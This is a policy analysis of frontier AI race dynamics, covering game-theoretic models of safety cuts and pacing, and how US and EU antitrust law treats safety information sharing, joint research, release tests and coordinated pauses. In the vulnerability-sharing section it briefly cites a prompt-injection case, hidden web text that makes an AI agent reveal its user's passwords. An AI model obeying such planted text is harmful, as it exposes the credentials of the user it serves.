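Now suppose neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own, except that every value between 0 and 0.6 is equally likely. A team that cuts its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning but makes the AI it might build more dangerous. Both teams settle on a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If their capabilities were public, the average lead would be 0.2 and the average chance of disaster 80 per cent. *Racing to the precipice* therefore finds, surprisingly, that teams take more risks when they know more about each other.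 Adding teams can also increase the danger. Five teams with no knowledge of anyone's capability would each choose a safety level of only 0.12, making the chance of disaster 88 per cent.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more favourable conclusion about openness. In their model, countries compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they learn that they are close. Overall, they find that public information is less risky than private information. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Armstrong's model is an extreme case, since even the smallest lead wins outright.

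In both models, information about capability does harm when rivals are close together, as frontier companies are. An inspector could avoid much of this harm by reporting only whether a company had kept its promise, not how capable it was. For example, METR could tell Anthropic that OpenAI had not begun a training run above an agreed size, and keep OpenAI's test scores private. If companies published their perplexity figures instead, each could see roughly how close the others were.

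Faster news about compliance can occasionally do harm. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models companies that fear a rival will never stop, whatever happens. When news travels slowly, waiting for proof that the rival has stopped is a poor option, so two willing companies may both stop on an agreed date. Faster news makes waiting more attractive, and if each waits for the other, neither stops. In their example, a company that gives its rival only an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop can join a simultaneous stop if news takes at least about 2.3 units of the model's time to arrive. With somewhat faster news, racing becomes the only outcome. Once news takes less than about 0.56 units, a company can stop first and rely on a willing rival to follow. The problem disappears in this example if each company puts the chance above about 12 per cent, so it mainly concerns rivals with almost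 no trust in each other.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, who were all at OpenAI at the time, set out what makes rivals more likely to cooperate on safety. By cooperation they mean that each company invests an acceptable amount in responsible development, while still competing on everything else. They give five conditions:

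1. High trust, meaning that each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate.
2. Shared upside, meaning that both gain a lot if both cooperate.
3. Low exposure, meaning that a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not.
4. Low advantage, meaning that a company gains little by cheating a cooperative rival.
5. Shared downside, meaning that both lose a lot if neither cooperates.

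The conditions come from comparing two expected values. If p is the chance that the rival will cooperate, a company should cooperate when

p × (value if both cooperate) + (1 − p) × (value of cooperating alone)

is greater than

p × (value of cheating a cooperator) + (1 − p) × (value if neither cooperates).

In the earlier example, suppose a company must choose at the outset between racing and holding back until it discovers a breach. If each side takes one quarter to discover a breach, the company should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than a 9 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. If discovery takes four quarters, that threshold rises to 77 per cent. Inspection that finds breaches quickly can therefore make up for a lack of trust. The calculation leaves out the option of racing at first and stopping once the company has proof that its rival is holding back. The temptation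 to do this drives the result in *Racing to Ruin*.

Askell and colleagues also explain when their analysis would matter less. They assume that the first company to develop a system gains at least a moderate advantage. Sometimes the second company does better because it can copy the first one's research and learn from its mistakes, so companies have less reason to rush. If progress is so fast that one breakthrough settles the contest, the contest is closer to a one-round game, and the prospect of future cooperation has little value.

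Real breaches are harder to define than breaches in a model. A company may invest too little in safety without realising it, or disagree with its rival about what it promised. Some forgiveness could therefore help keep one misunderstanding from ending cooperation for good. For example, rivals might respond to a suspected breach by suspending the agreement for a quarter instead of racing forever. That would limit the damage from a false alarm, but it would also weaken the punishment for a real breach.

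OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A rival that believed this would have had less reason to cut corners on safety near the end of a close race. But the wording left OpenAI to judge whether the rival qualified.

People do not always respond to risk as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind. Each participant's accumulated risk could reach at most 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The size of the risk affected what they chose, but so did early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind. The experiment suggests that a company might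 break an agreement because its leaders felt they were losing, even if patience would have earned it more. However, the participants were not running companies, so the experiment cannot predict what Altman or Amodei would do.

### Promises that a company is free not to make

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues studied whether voluntary promises can work when only those who make them face punishment. They built on the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers compete over many rounds for a large prize. Safe work costs more and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work proceeds at a higher speed, s. An unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

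In the model, unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but risk losing the prize. When the prize is large, two unsafe developers earn s × (1 − risk) times as much as two safe ones, so safety is better for the pair if the risk is above 1 − 1/s. But developers tend to copy whatever has earned others the most, and this leads them to safety without outside help only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is between the two thresholds, both developers would do better if both were safe, but they usually end up unsafe.

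Han and his co-authors then let developers promise each other to be safe. A promise takes effect only if both sides make it. If a developer breaks its promise, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to promise faces no penalty, but those willing to promise will not act safely when they compete with it.

In calculations for a population of 100 developers, this arrangement reduced unsafe work in the middle range of risk. It also left developers free to take risks below 33 per cent, where speed is better for everyone in the model. A penalty on all unsafe work could have slowed those developers unnecessarily. The arrangement worked less well when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as it slowed the cheat. Some developers then made promises and broke them.

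Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same is similarly conditional. The model simply assumes that a punished developer slows down, but real companies lack such a punishment. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's reputation, though a company that has just gained a large lead may not care much about that.

A more serious limitation is that a disaster in this model harms only the unsafe developer, not its careful rival or the public. That is why a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable in the model. If a disaster would ruin everyone, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a developer that refused to promise would endanger all the others, and the freedom to stay out would be the main weakness of the arrangement.

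### When joint research leads to more research

A company can benefit from a rival's safety research without contributing to it, so each may leave the work to the other. In 1988 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin worked out when rivals do more research if they plan it together than if they plan it separately. In their model, two firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce and how much to spend on research that lowers its production costs. If one firm's research lowers its own unit cost by x, it lowers the other's by σx, where the spillover σ is between 0 and 1.

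Firm 1's profit, before it pays for research, rises with the square of

M + (2 − σ)x₁ + (2σ − 1)x₂,

where M is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the firms' original unit cost. The last term shows what the rival's research does to firm 1. It lowers firm 1's own costs, which contributes 2σ, but it also makes the rival a stronger competitor, which takes away 1. Firm 1 gains overall only if σ is greater than one half.

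A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores how its research affects its rival, so it gives each unit of research a weight of 2 − σ. Firms that set their budgets together also count their effect on each other, so the weight becomes (2 − σ) + (2σ − 1) = 1 + σ. Cooperation therefore raises research effort when σ is above one half and lowers it when σ is below one half.

Rival firms may do much more or much less research when they set their budgets together, depending on the spillover, which is the share of one firm's cost reduction that its rival also gets. Suppose that lowering unit costs by x requires x² of research spending, and that the market price falls by 1 for each extra unit sold. Firms that set their budgets together then do 78 per cent more research than firms that decide separately if the spillover is 0.8, but 40 per cent less if it is 0.2.

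An agreement to share results can reduce research if the firms still set their budgets separately. If the firms in the second case agreed to share everything, raising the spillover to 1, each would cut its research by 46 per cent because it could rely on the other's. If they also set their budgets together, each would do 52 per cent more research than before the agreement. This suggests a possible weakness in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which doesn't oblige anyone to pay for the research that produces the information. The Forum's AI Safety Fund does pool money, but very little.

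When the result is applied to AI, the cost of making a model safe enough to sell takes the place of the cost of production. The spillover is probably high for a defence against a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, or for a good test of whether a model is deceiving its developer. It is probably low for a fix that depends on one company's training data or on the internal design of its models. These are guesses, because nobody appears to have measured the spillover from a safety finding.

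The threshold of one half also depends on how the firms compete. If they sold unrelated products, another firm's lower costs would not hurt them, and cooperation would raise research effort with any spillover. AI companies are close competitors, but they share some of the damage when one has an accident, because customers and regulators may become wary of the whole industry. That gives each company an extra reason to want its rivals' models to be safe, so joint budgets might increase safety research even with a spillover somewhat below one half.

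### When a safety finding also speeds up the race

A finding that spreads easily between companies can still make a safety agreement harder to keep if it helps them build competing products. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Christiano, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It described how to train an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred, so that the system could learn goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used this kind of training to make language models follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The joint safety research also helped create ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year, and the two companies now compete over products of this kind.

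The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can show when this is a problem. If the risk is constant once companies go beyond what safety knowledge can handle, they can sustain pacing when the risk is at least

(top speed − speed of safety) × (α − β).

Suppose α − β is 1, capability's top speed is 1 and safety advances at 0.5. Pacing then requires a risk of at least 0.5. A finding that raised the speed of safety to 0.7 would lower the required risk to 0.3, so the companies could agree to pace when the danger was smaller. But a finding that made both safety and capability advance 20 per cent faster would widen the gap between them to 0.6, so the companies would need to face more danger before they had reason to slow down.

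A test for deception should mainly help safety, although a company could use the results to build a more reliable product. Training models to follow instructions helps both safety and products. Research that makes a safety commitment easier to keep can also help both. If joint research halved the computing power needed for monitoring, companies would have less reason to stop monitoring, but they could also use the computing power they saved to train their next models.

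### What measurements would decide between the models

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster would ruin both companies, while Han and his co-authors assume that it would ruin only the careless one. How Anthropic's shares moved after the next serious accident at OpenAI could provide some evidence, by showing whether investors expected Anthropic to suffer too or to gain OpenAI's customers. One accident would not be enough, because other news also moves share prices. Investors may also be wrong about a disaster worse than any they have seen.

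The lag between a violation and its detection is easier to measure. A developer could secretly start a harmless training run that appeared to break an agreement, then record how long its embedded evaluators took to notice. If they took five months, and companies were typically three months apart, a company that cheated could more than double a typical lead before anyone responded. Repeating the drill would also show how often evaluators raised false alarms.

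Evaluators could also keep a confidential record of how long each company tested a model before release and how close it believed its rivals were. Shorter testing after a company learned that a rival had nearly caught up would support Armstrong's warning about information, while longer testing after it discovered a comfortable lead would support the more hopeful side of Emery-Xu's account. Knowing which effect was larger would help the companies decide whether to share capability scores with each other or only with an inspector.

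Two companies could estimate the spillover by trying each other's safety techniques on their own models. If a technique developed at Anthropic reduced harmful answers by 10 percentage points there and by 7 at OpenAI, the spillover would be roughly 0.7. The companies should also check whether the technique improved their models' performance on ordinary tasks or reduced the computing power needed to train them. A technique with a spillover of 0.7 and little effect on capability would be a good candidate for a joint budget. If it also made both companies' models much more capable, the companies would have reason to settle the terms of a pacing agreement before sharing it.

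## What antitrust law allows rivals to agree on

A pacing agreement lasts longer if its terms are clear, inspectors can detect breaches and violators are penalized. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that commitments, notices, verification and penalties are also evidence that competitors made an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court but easier to break. The kinds of cooperation that would do most to slow a race therefore carry the most legal risk.

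### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, so courts read it as a ban on unreasonable restraints. It applies only to agreements. If Anthropic delays a training run and OpenAI, after reading the announcement, decides to delay one too, neither has broken the law. If their chief executives agree on both delays, the companies may have broken it, even without a written agreement.

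Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, because such agreements almost always harm customers. Examples include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The plaintiff has to prove that the companies made the agreement, and the companies cannot defend it by showing that it did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, for example by keeping a better product off the market. The companies must then show that it also helped competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Most plaintiffs fail at the first step, so the choice between the two tests often decides the case.

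Under the doctrine of ancillary restraints, a restriction that would be illegal by itself may be lawful if it serves a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary for it. Two developers that open a joint testing laboratory can promise not to copy each other's models, because neither would bring its models there otherwise. They cannot also promise to charge the same subscription price, because the laboratory would work without that promise.

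A company convicted under section 1 faces a fine of up to $100 million, or more if the gain or loss was large, and an executive faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for plain cartels, but customers can sue over any breach and recover three times their loss. Even an investigation that finds no breach is expensive. Clubic reports that an investigation could last for years, require millions of pages of documents and let officials seize the devices of several hundred employees.

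### Sharing a vulnerability

Suppose OpenAI discovers that hidden text on a web page can make an AI agent reveal its user's passwords, and that the same attack works on Claude and Gemini. If it warns Anthropic and Google, all three can protect their customers sooner without learning each other's prices or product plans. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would struggle to find anyone the warning harmed.

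The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement in April 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, the statement focuses on technical details, such as the signature of an attack or a defence against it, rather than prices, costs or strategic plans. In 2000 the Justice Department had told the Electric Power Research Institute that it would not challenge a plan for power companies to exchange security information. Congress added a statutory exemption for sharing cyber-threat information in 2015.

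The 2014 statement applies well to the password trick, but it does not clearly cover a warning that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Mondaq adds that the statement does not necessarily resolve questions about companies coordinating on capabilities or release dates. Even a sincere warning can reveal commercial information, such as when an unreleased model is likely to go on sale.

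Under antitrust law, how companies respond to a shared warning can matter more than the warning itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have exchanged methods of detecting firms that copy their models. If each company decides for itself which accounts to close, the exchange resembles sharing information about hackers. If they agree to refuse the same customers, it starts to look like a group boycott, which courts sometimes condemn outright. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, would not discuss the companies' exchange and said only that his team monitored it.

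Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, limit the sensitive information they exchange and keep making their own decisions. If rivals share reports of a vulnerability, for example, security engineers rather than sales staff could handle the reports and remove customers' names and launch dates. No company would promise to respond in a particular way.

### A joint research project

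Three developers might each lend ten researchers and some computing power to a laboratory that studies how to detect deception in models. They could argue that this avoids paying for the same experiments three times, and that none of them would fund the work adequately alone. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's economic model of joint research supports their argument if findings spread easily between companies.

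In the same model, rivals that set their research budgets together do less research if the findings do not spread easily, which supports a plaintiff's case. Few companies can study the inside of a frontier model, and if the leading three combine their efforts, fewer independent teams remain to notice what the joint team misses. Under their guidelines of 2000 on collaboration between competitors, the agencies would not normally challenge a research project if at least three comparable independent efforts remained outside it.

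The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. According to the newsletter aicentral, they opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026, took comments until May and had not issued a replacement by the time the newsletter was published. The International Center for Law & Economics recommended a market-share threshold of 25 per cent for research collaborations, which could exclude a project between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

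Companies excluded from a joint project may also object. The aicentral newsletter describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. An article in ProMarket argued that the arrangement could breach section 1. A company outside the project could complain that its competitors had a better tool. Anthropic could reply that a model so good at hacking was too dangerous to sell to everyone. A court would have to decide whether Anthropic needed to exclude that company to limit the danger.

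A joint laboratory can reduce these risks by setting a written scope and an end date, and by using researchers who are not also working on their employers' products. It should leave members free to do competing research and adopt better safeguards. It can also license its results to outsiders on reasonable terms.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and extended to joint production in 1993, gives joint research projects some protection. Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, which weighs its effects on competition, rather than condemn it outright. This also applies to claims under similar state laws. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss rather than three times that amount. Customers who proved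 a $400 million loss would then receive $400 million, plus interest and legal costs, instead of $1.2 billion.

The act does not make a harmful venture legal. Its definition of a joint venture also generally excludes the agreements that most worry antitrust officials: restrictions on what members sell, exchanges of prices and costs that the research does not require, and limits on members' other research. The deception laboratory's experiments would qualify, but a side agreement to keep new models off the market would not. Holland & Knight therefore considers the act only partial protection for companies that want to pace development.

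Just Security says companies will generally be unable to use the notification process for AI safety work because the research moves too fast for formal contracts. That objection is a good one for quick exchanges of findings, but it applies less to planned projects. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a binding contract to test each other's models in 2026, and if they had signed one, they could probably have used the process.

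### How research on cleaner cars became collusion

American carmakers began working together on exhaust pollution in 1953, when Los Angeles had severe smog. In 1955 they agreed to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued their trade association and the four largest manufacturers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The department alleged that they had agreed to develop and install the equipment only together, so that none would gain an advantage by going first.

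The Department said that in 1961 the companies agreed not to fit a device to control engine fumes outside California until the 1963 models. They could have fitted it a year earlier, and some had been willing to. It also alleged that they agreed in 1964 to tell California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. After California approved devices made by independent suppliers, the carmakers found that they could equip their 1966 models.

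The American carmakers settled in the autumn of 1969 without a trial or an admission of guilt. The settlement barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and limited the joint statements they could make to regulators. They also had to license the shared patents royalty-free to anyone who asked.

In July 2021 the European Commission decided a similar case against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Their engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. A larger tank lets a car use more of the fluid, and so emit less nitrogen oxide, without more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014, the companies coordinated on tank sizes and on how much fluid the cars would use, so each knew that the others would not clean their exhaust much better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW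 about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on restricting technical development, without any price fixing or dividing of customers.

The Commission also told the companies that it accepted parts of their cooperation: standardising the opening for filling the tank, discussing quality standards for the fluid and jointly developing software to control the dose. This work made the technology easier to use and left each company free to sell a cleaner car. The companies broke the law through their understanding that none of them would do so.

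The terms of a research agreement alone can have a similar effect. Under one such agreement, an American carmaker that invented a better pollution control had to give it to its rivals for free, so it had little reason to invent one.

AI companies could make much the same mistake as the German carmakers if they agreed to limit their safeguards. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models need. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that each would use *at least* that much for monitoring, either could still offer a safer product, but an agreement to use *no more* than that would limit safety.

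A pacing agreement would hold back capability to gain safety, whereas the carmakers were accused of holding back safety to avoid competing on it. This difference makes pacing easier to defend to the public but may help less in an American court, because both kinds of agreement deprive customers of a product that a competitor would otherwise have offered.

### A common release test

If three companies agree that an independent laboratory will test every new model for hacking ability before release, customers get a comparison they can trust. Because industry standards can benefit customers in this way, courts usually judge them under the rule of reason. One expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thinks a standard-setting organisation could address AI safety within existing law.

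Companies can also use standards against competitors. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas industry association had denied its heater a seal of approval after tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas suppliers refused to provide fuel for unapproved heaters. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because this could be an illegal boycott. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the Court refused to treat this as lobbying exempt from antitrust law.

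For AI, the equivalent of gas is computing power, which Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent to other developers, including their competitors. If they agreed not to supply anyone whose model had failed the test, a start-up could be shut out by a decision its rivals helped make. The test would be much easier to defend if its only penalty were a published score.

The ancillary restraints doctrine helps determine how much delay a test can justify. If the laboratory needs 30 days to examine a model, a rule against releasing it until then may be part of the test. If the companies agree to wait 90 days, they have to justify the other 60 separately. They might cite the time needed to fix faults, but a company whose model passed without faults could object to waiting.

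Lawyers look for a standards body to have open membership, published criteria, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. Under a law Congress passed in 2004, a body with these features can also get the 1984 act's protection against triple damages. That protection covers the organisation but not the companies taking part, so a body such as SAFA might qualify while its founders remained exposed to triple damages. The founders would be safer if the laboratory's own staff scored the models and told competitors only whether a model had passed.

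### An agreement to delay training

An agreement to stop training or releasing models looks like a joint limit on output. Felstead argues that a court that saw it that way could condemn it without considering its purpose. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful. One of the Chamber's experts thinks the case arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing lost competition against benefits unrelated to competition, such as safety.

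Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their pay. They argued that higher fees would improve their clients' defence, but in *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal regardless.

Defenders of a pause can argue that courts condemn a type of agreement outright only after long experience with its effects, which courts lack for AI safety pauses. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league needs some cooperation to exist, but it still found the limits illegal. The comparison only partly helps AI companies, because a company can build a model without its rivals' cooperation.

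David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output. If so, safety counts as a benefit to competition, and the companies have a way round the *Professional Engineers* decision. Suppose a disaster would shut the industry for ten years, and a three-month pause lowers the chance of it from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. The pause loses three months of output but saves an expected 0.03 × 120 = 3.6 months. The companies would have to prove those percentages, which nobody can measure. Lawrence also relies on the ancillary restraints doctrine, which, as Clubic explains, becomes much weaker if the pause is the agreement's main purpose.

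The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until they meet agreed safety thresholds. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but there is little assurance that anyone will. A formal agreement gives more assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. Each developer could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, but one developer's failed test would still halt another's work. Courts have sometimes treated separate contracts with a shared middleman as one conspiracy when each company signed on the understanding that the others would too.

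Publicly inviting a rival to cooperate can also create antitrust risk. In 2006 Valassis, a producer of newspaper inserts, settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had used a call with investors to invite its rival to end a price war. A hostile lawyer could compare this with Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if its competitors verifiably did so. Anthropic has the better argument, because it was openly discussing public policy and the Constitution protects companies that ask the government for laws, even laws that would reduce competition.

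Holland & Knight recommends involving the government and considering a statutory safe harbour before companies agree on the pace of development. It also notes that embedded evaluators require no coordination between companies. If developers still wanted a joint pause, they would do better to limit it to a named danger and a fixed period, and let an independent body decide when it starts. These precautions might help under the rule of reason, but not if a court treated the agreement as automatically illegal.

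### What a business review letter can do

A company that is unsure whether a plan is legal under antitrust law can ask the Antitrust Division for a business review letter. The company describes the plan and provides supporting documents. The Division may ask for more information and interview competitors and customers. It then replies that it has no present intention to sue, that it might sue, or that it will not give an opinion. It normally publishes both the request and its reply.

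A favourable letter covers only the conduct the company described, and the Division can later change its position. However, the Division says it has never brought a criminal case after giving a favourable letter to a company that had fully disclosed its plans. The letter does not bind customers, states or the Federal Trade Commission, which issues its own advisory opinions. A judge in a private lawsuit may still find the government's reasoning persuasive.

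Just Security objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for urgent collaboration. The Department has moved faster in an emergency. In 2020 it aimed to answer requests about Covid-19 within seven days of receiving the information it needed, and it soon cleared a plan by medical distributors to supply protective equipment. It could also speed up reviews for AI companies, though a common safety test would raise harder questions than delivering masks and gloves.

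Two of the Chamber's experts suggested using such letters for AI safety. One stressed that replies should be prompt, and the other wished they had more confidence in the current agencies.

### The dispute over a waiver

In September, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight, he suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Three days later, Lehane said that OpenAI needed no waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google. They could both be right, since Lehane was defending talks about safety and Amodei wanted rivals to be free to agree on limits to development. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for collective safety work than the dispute suggests, which supports Lehane's side.

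Mediation would protect the companies less than Amodei's footnote implies. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity. An agency also cannot create a full waiver by itself. Mondaq illustrates this with a January 2025 Federal Trade Commission statement on workers who organise, in which the agency could interpret an existing exemption but not create a new one.

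The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could achieve the agreement's purpose. The administration would have to connect an agreement on the pace of AI development to national defence, and it does not appear to have proposed one.

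Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. None had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He also said the administration was considering updating the 2014 cyber-threat guidance for AI. By 7 October, Law360 had reported that companies had approached Congress and regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Neither agency appears to have published new guidance or a letter on the matter by early December.

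The companies may have had good reason not to request a letter in September. A request needs a specific plan, and SAFA's founders had not yet settled whether it would test models. Customers suing the companies could also have used a refusal against them.

Senators Schiff and Banks proposed an antitrust exemption in a July amendment to the defence bill, printed after *Senate Resolution 801* in the Congressional Record (2026). It would cover both sharing information and coordination on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the training or release of AI, though press summaries described only the information sharing. The companies would have to tell the attorney general in writing beforehand, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. Covered risks include weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement.

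Under the amendment, companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively for a safety purpose, with no more than an insubstantial part of what they shared serving any other purpose. A delay that also saved each company billions of dollars would invite a dispute over whether safety was the only purpose. The amendment protects companies that exchange information or assistance "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating" a delay, but it does not plainly protect the delay itself. The requirement to notify the attorney general of a "proposed coordinated delay" suggests that Congress would mean to protect both.

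A similar amendment by Representative Bob Latta, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would require notice to both agencies and let either ask a court to stop a collaboration that was dishonest or unreasonably anticompetitive. Neither amendment requires the companies to wait for approval after giving notice. Latta's would also keep the notice secret, which allows less public scrutiny than a business review letter does. A smaller rival might therefore not learn that the leaders had agreed to slow down.

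| | What it covers | Protection from the federal agencies | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 statement | Technical information about cyber threats | Shows how they would judge an exchange | None directly |
| Research and production act | Joint research and some standards bodies | Requires the rule of reason | Limits damages if members notify |
| Business review letter | The plan in the request | States the Justice Department's present intention | None directly |
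| Schiff and Banks amendment | Safety exchanges, and coordinated delay after notice | A defence the companies must prove | The same defence |

Schiff, Banks and Latta also introduced the proposal as a separate bill. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters. The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee on 23 July, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026).

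The fate of the defence bill amendment is less clear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but the Congressional Record shows only that Schiff and Banks submitted their amendment in July, not that the Senate adopted it. Lawmakers were still trying to add other measures to the year-end defence bill in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). No exemption appears to have become law by early December, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January must be reintroduced.

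### European competition law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to $5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

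Some agreements, such as the car emissions cartel, restrict competition "by object", which means the Commission does not have to prove their effects. European law, unlike the American rule, lets companies try to justify even these agreements. They must show that the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The last condition would probably be the hardest for a pause by every leading developer to meet.

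The argument about catastrophe might be easier for the companies to make in the EU than in America. In its 2023 guidelines, the Commission accepts that some benefits to society can count if the people who receive them largely overlap with the customers the agreement harms. AI users would be among the victims of an AI disaster. But the Commission was writing about matters such as pollution, where companies can usually measure the benefit better than they can measure the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

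Joint research has clearer protection. A block exemption automatically permits research agreements that meet its conditions if the competitors have no more than 25 per cent of the market between them. It does not cover agreements that limit the companies' output or stop them from doing unrelated research. Companies with a larger combined share have to assess their own agreements. Rivals can generally agree on a common test if anyone can take part in setting it, the process is transparent, nobody has to adopt it and outsiders can use it on fair terms. The European Commission can issue an informal guidance letter on a new question, but the letter does not bind the European courts.

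### What would settle the question

The most useful guidance would be a business review letter from the Justice Department about a real plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could describe a 30-day release test, run by an independent laboratory and open to every developer. They could ask separately about a clause requiring all three to suspend similar training for up to 60 days if a model crossed a defined danger level. If the Department cleared the test but not the suspension, it would confirm that rivals may study a danger together but may not agree to pause training while they fix it. If it cleared both, the companies could begin without a new statute, but customers could still sue.

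Only Congress or the courts could remove that threat. The customers' lawsuit filed in September may not settle the question, because the judge could dismiss it for lack of evidence of a deal. The decisive case would involve a written pacing agreement that the companies admitted making. An appeals court, and eventually the Supreme Court, would have to decide whether such an agreement is automatically illegal under section 1 and, if not, whether preventing a catastrophe counts as a benefit to competition. To get that answer, companies would first have to sign the agreement and risk triple damages. A federal law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same danger level would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring with one another.

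## How self-policing and shared research have fared in other industries

Other industries have policed themselves or pooled safety information for decades, with mixed results. European carmakers, for example, turned joint research on cleaner engines into collusion. These industries' records are useful because AI developers have made formal safety promises only since 2023, too short a time to show whether such arrangements last.

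### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before then, many American utilities had managed nuclear plants much like coal plants. Their executives watched output and left the difficult daily work to others, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite evidence that electric utilities as a group lost market value, and regulators approved no new plant for more than 30 years.

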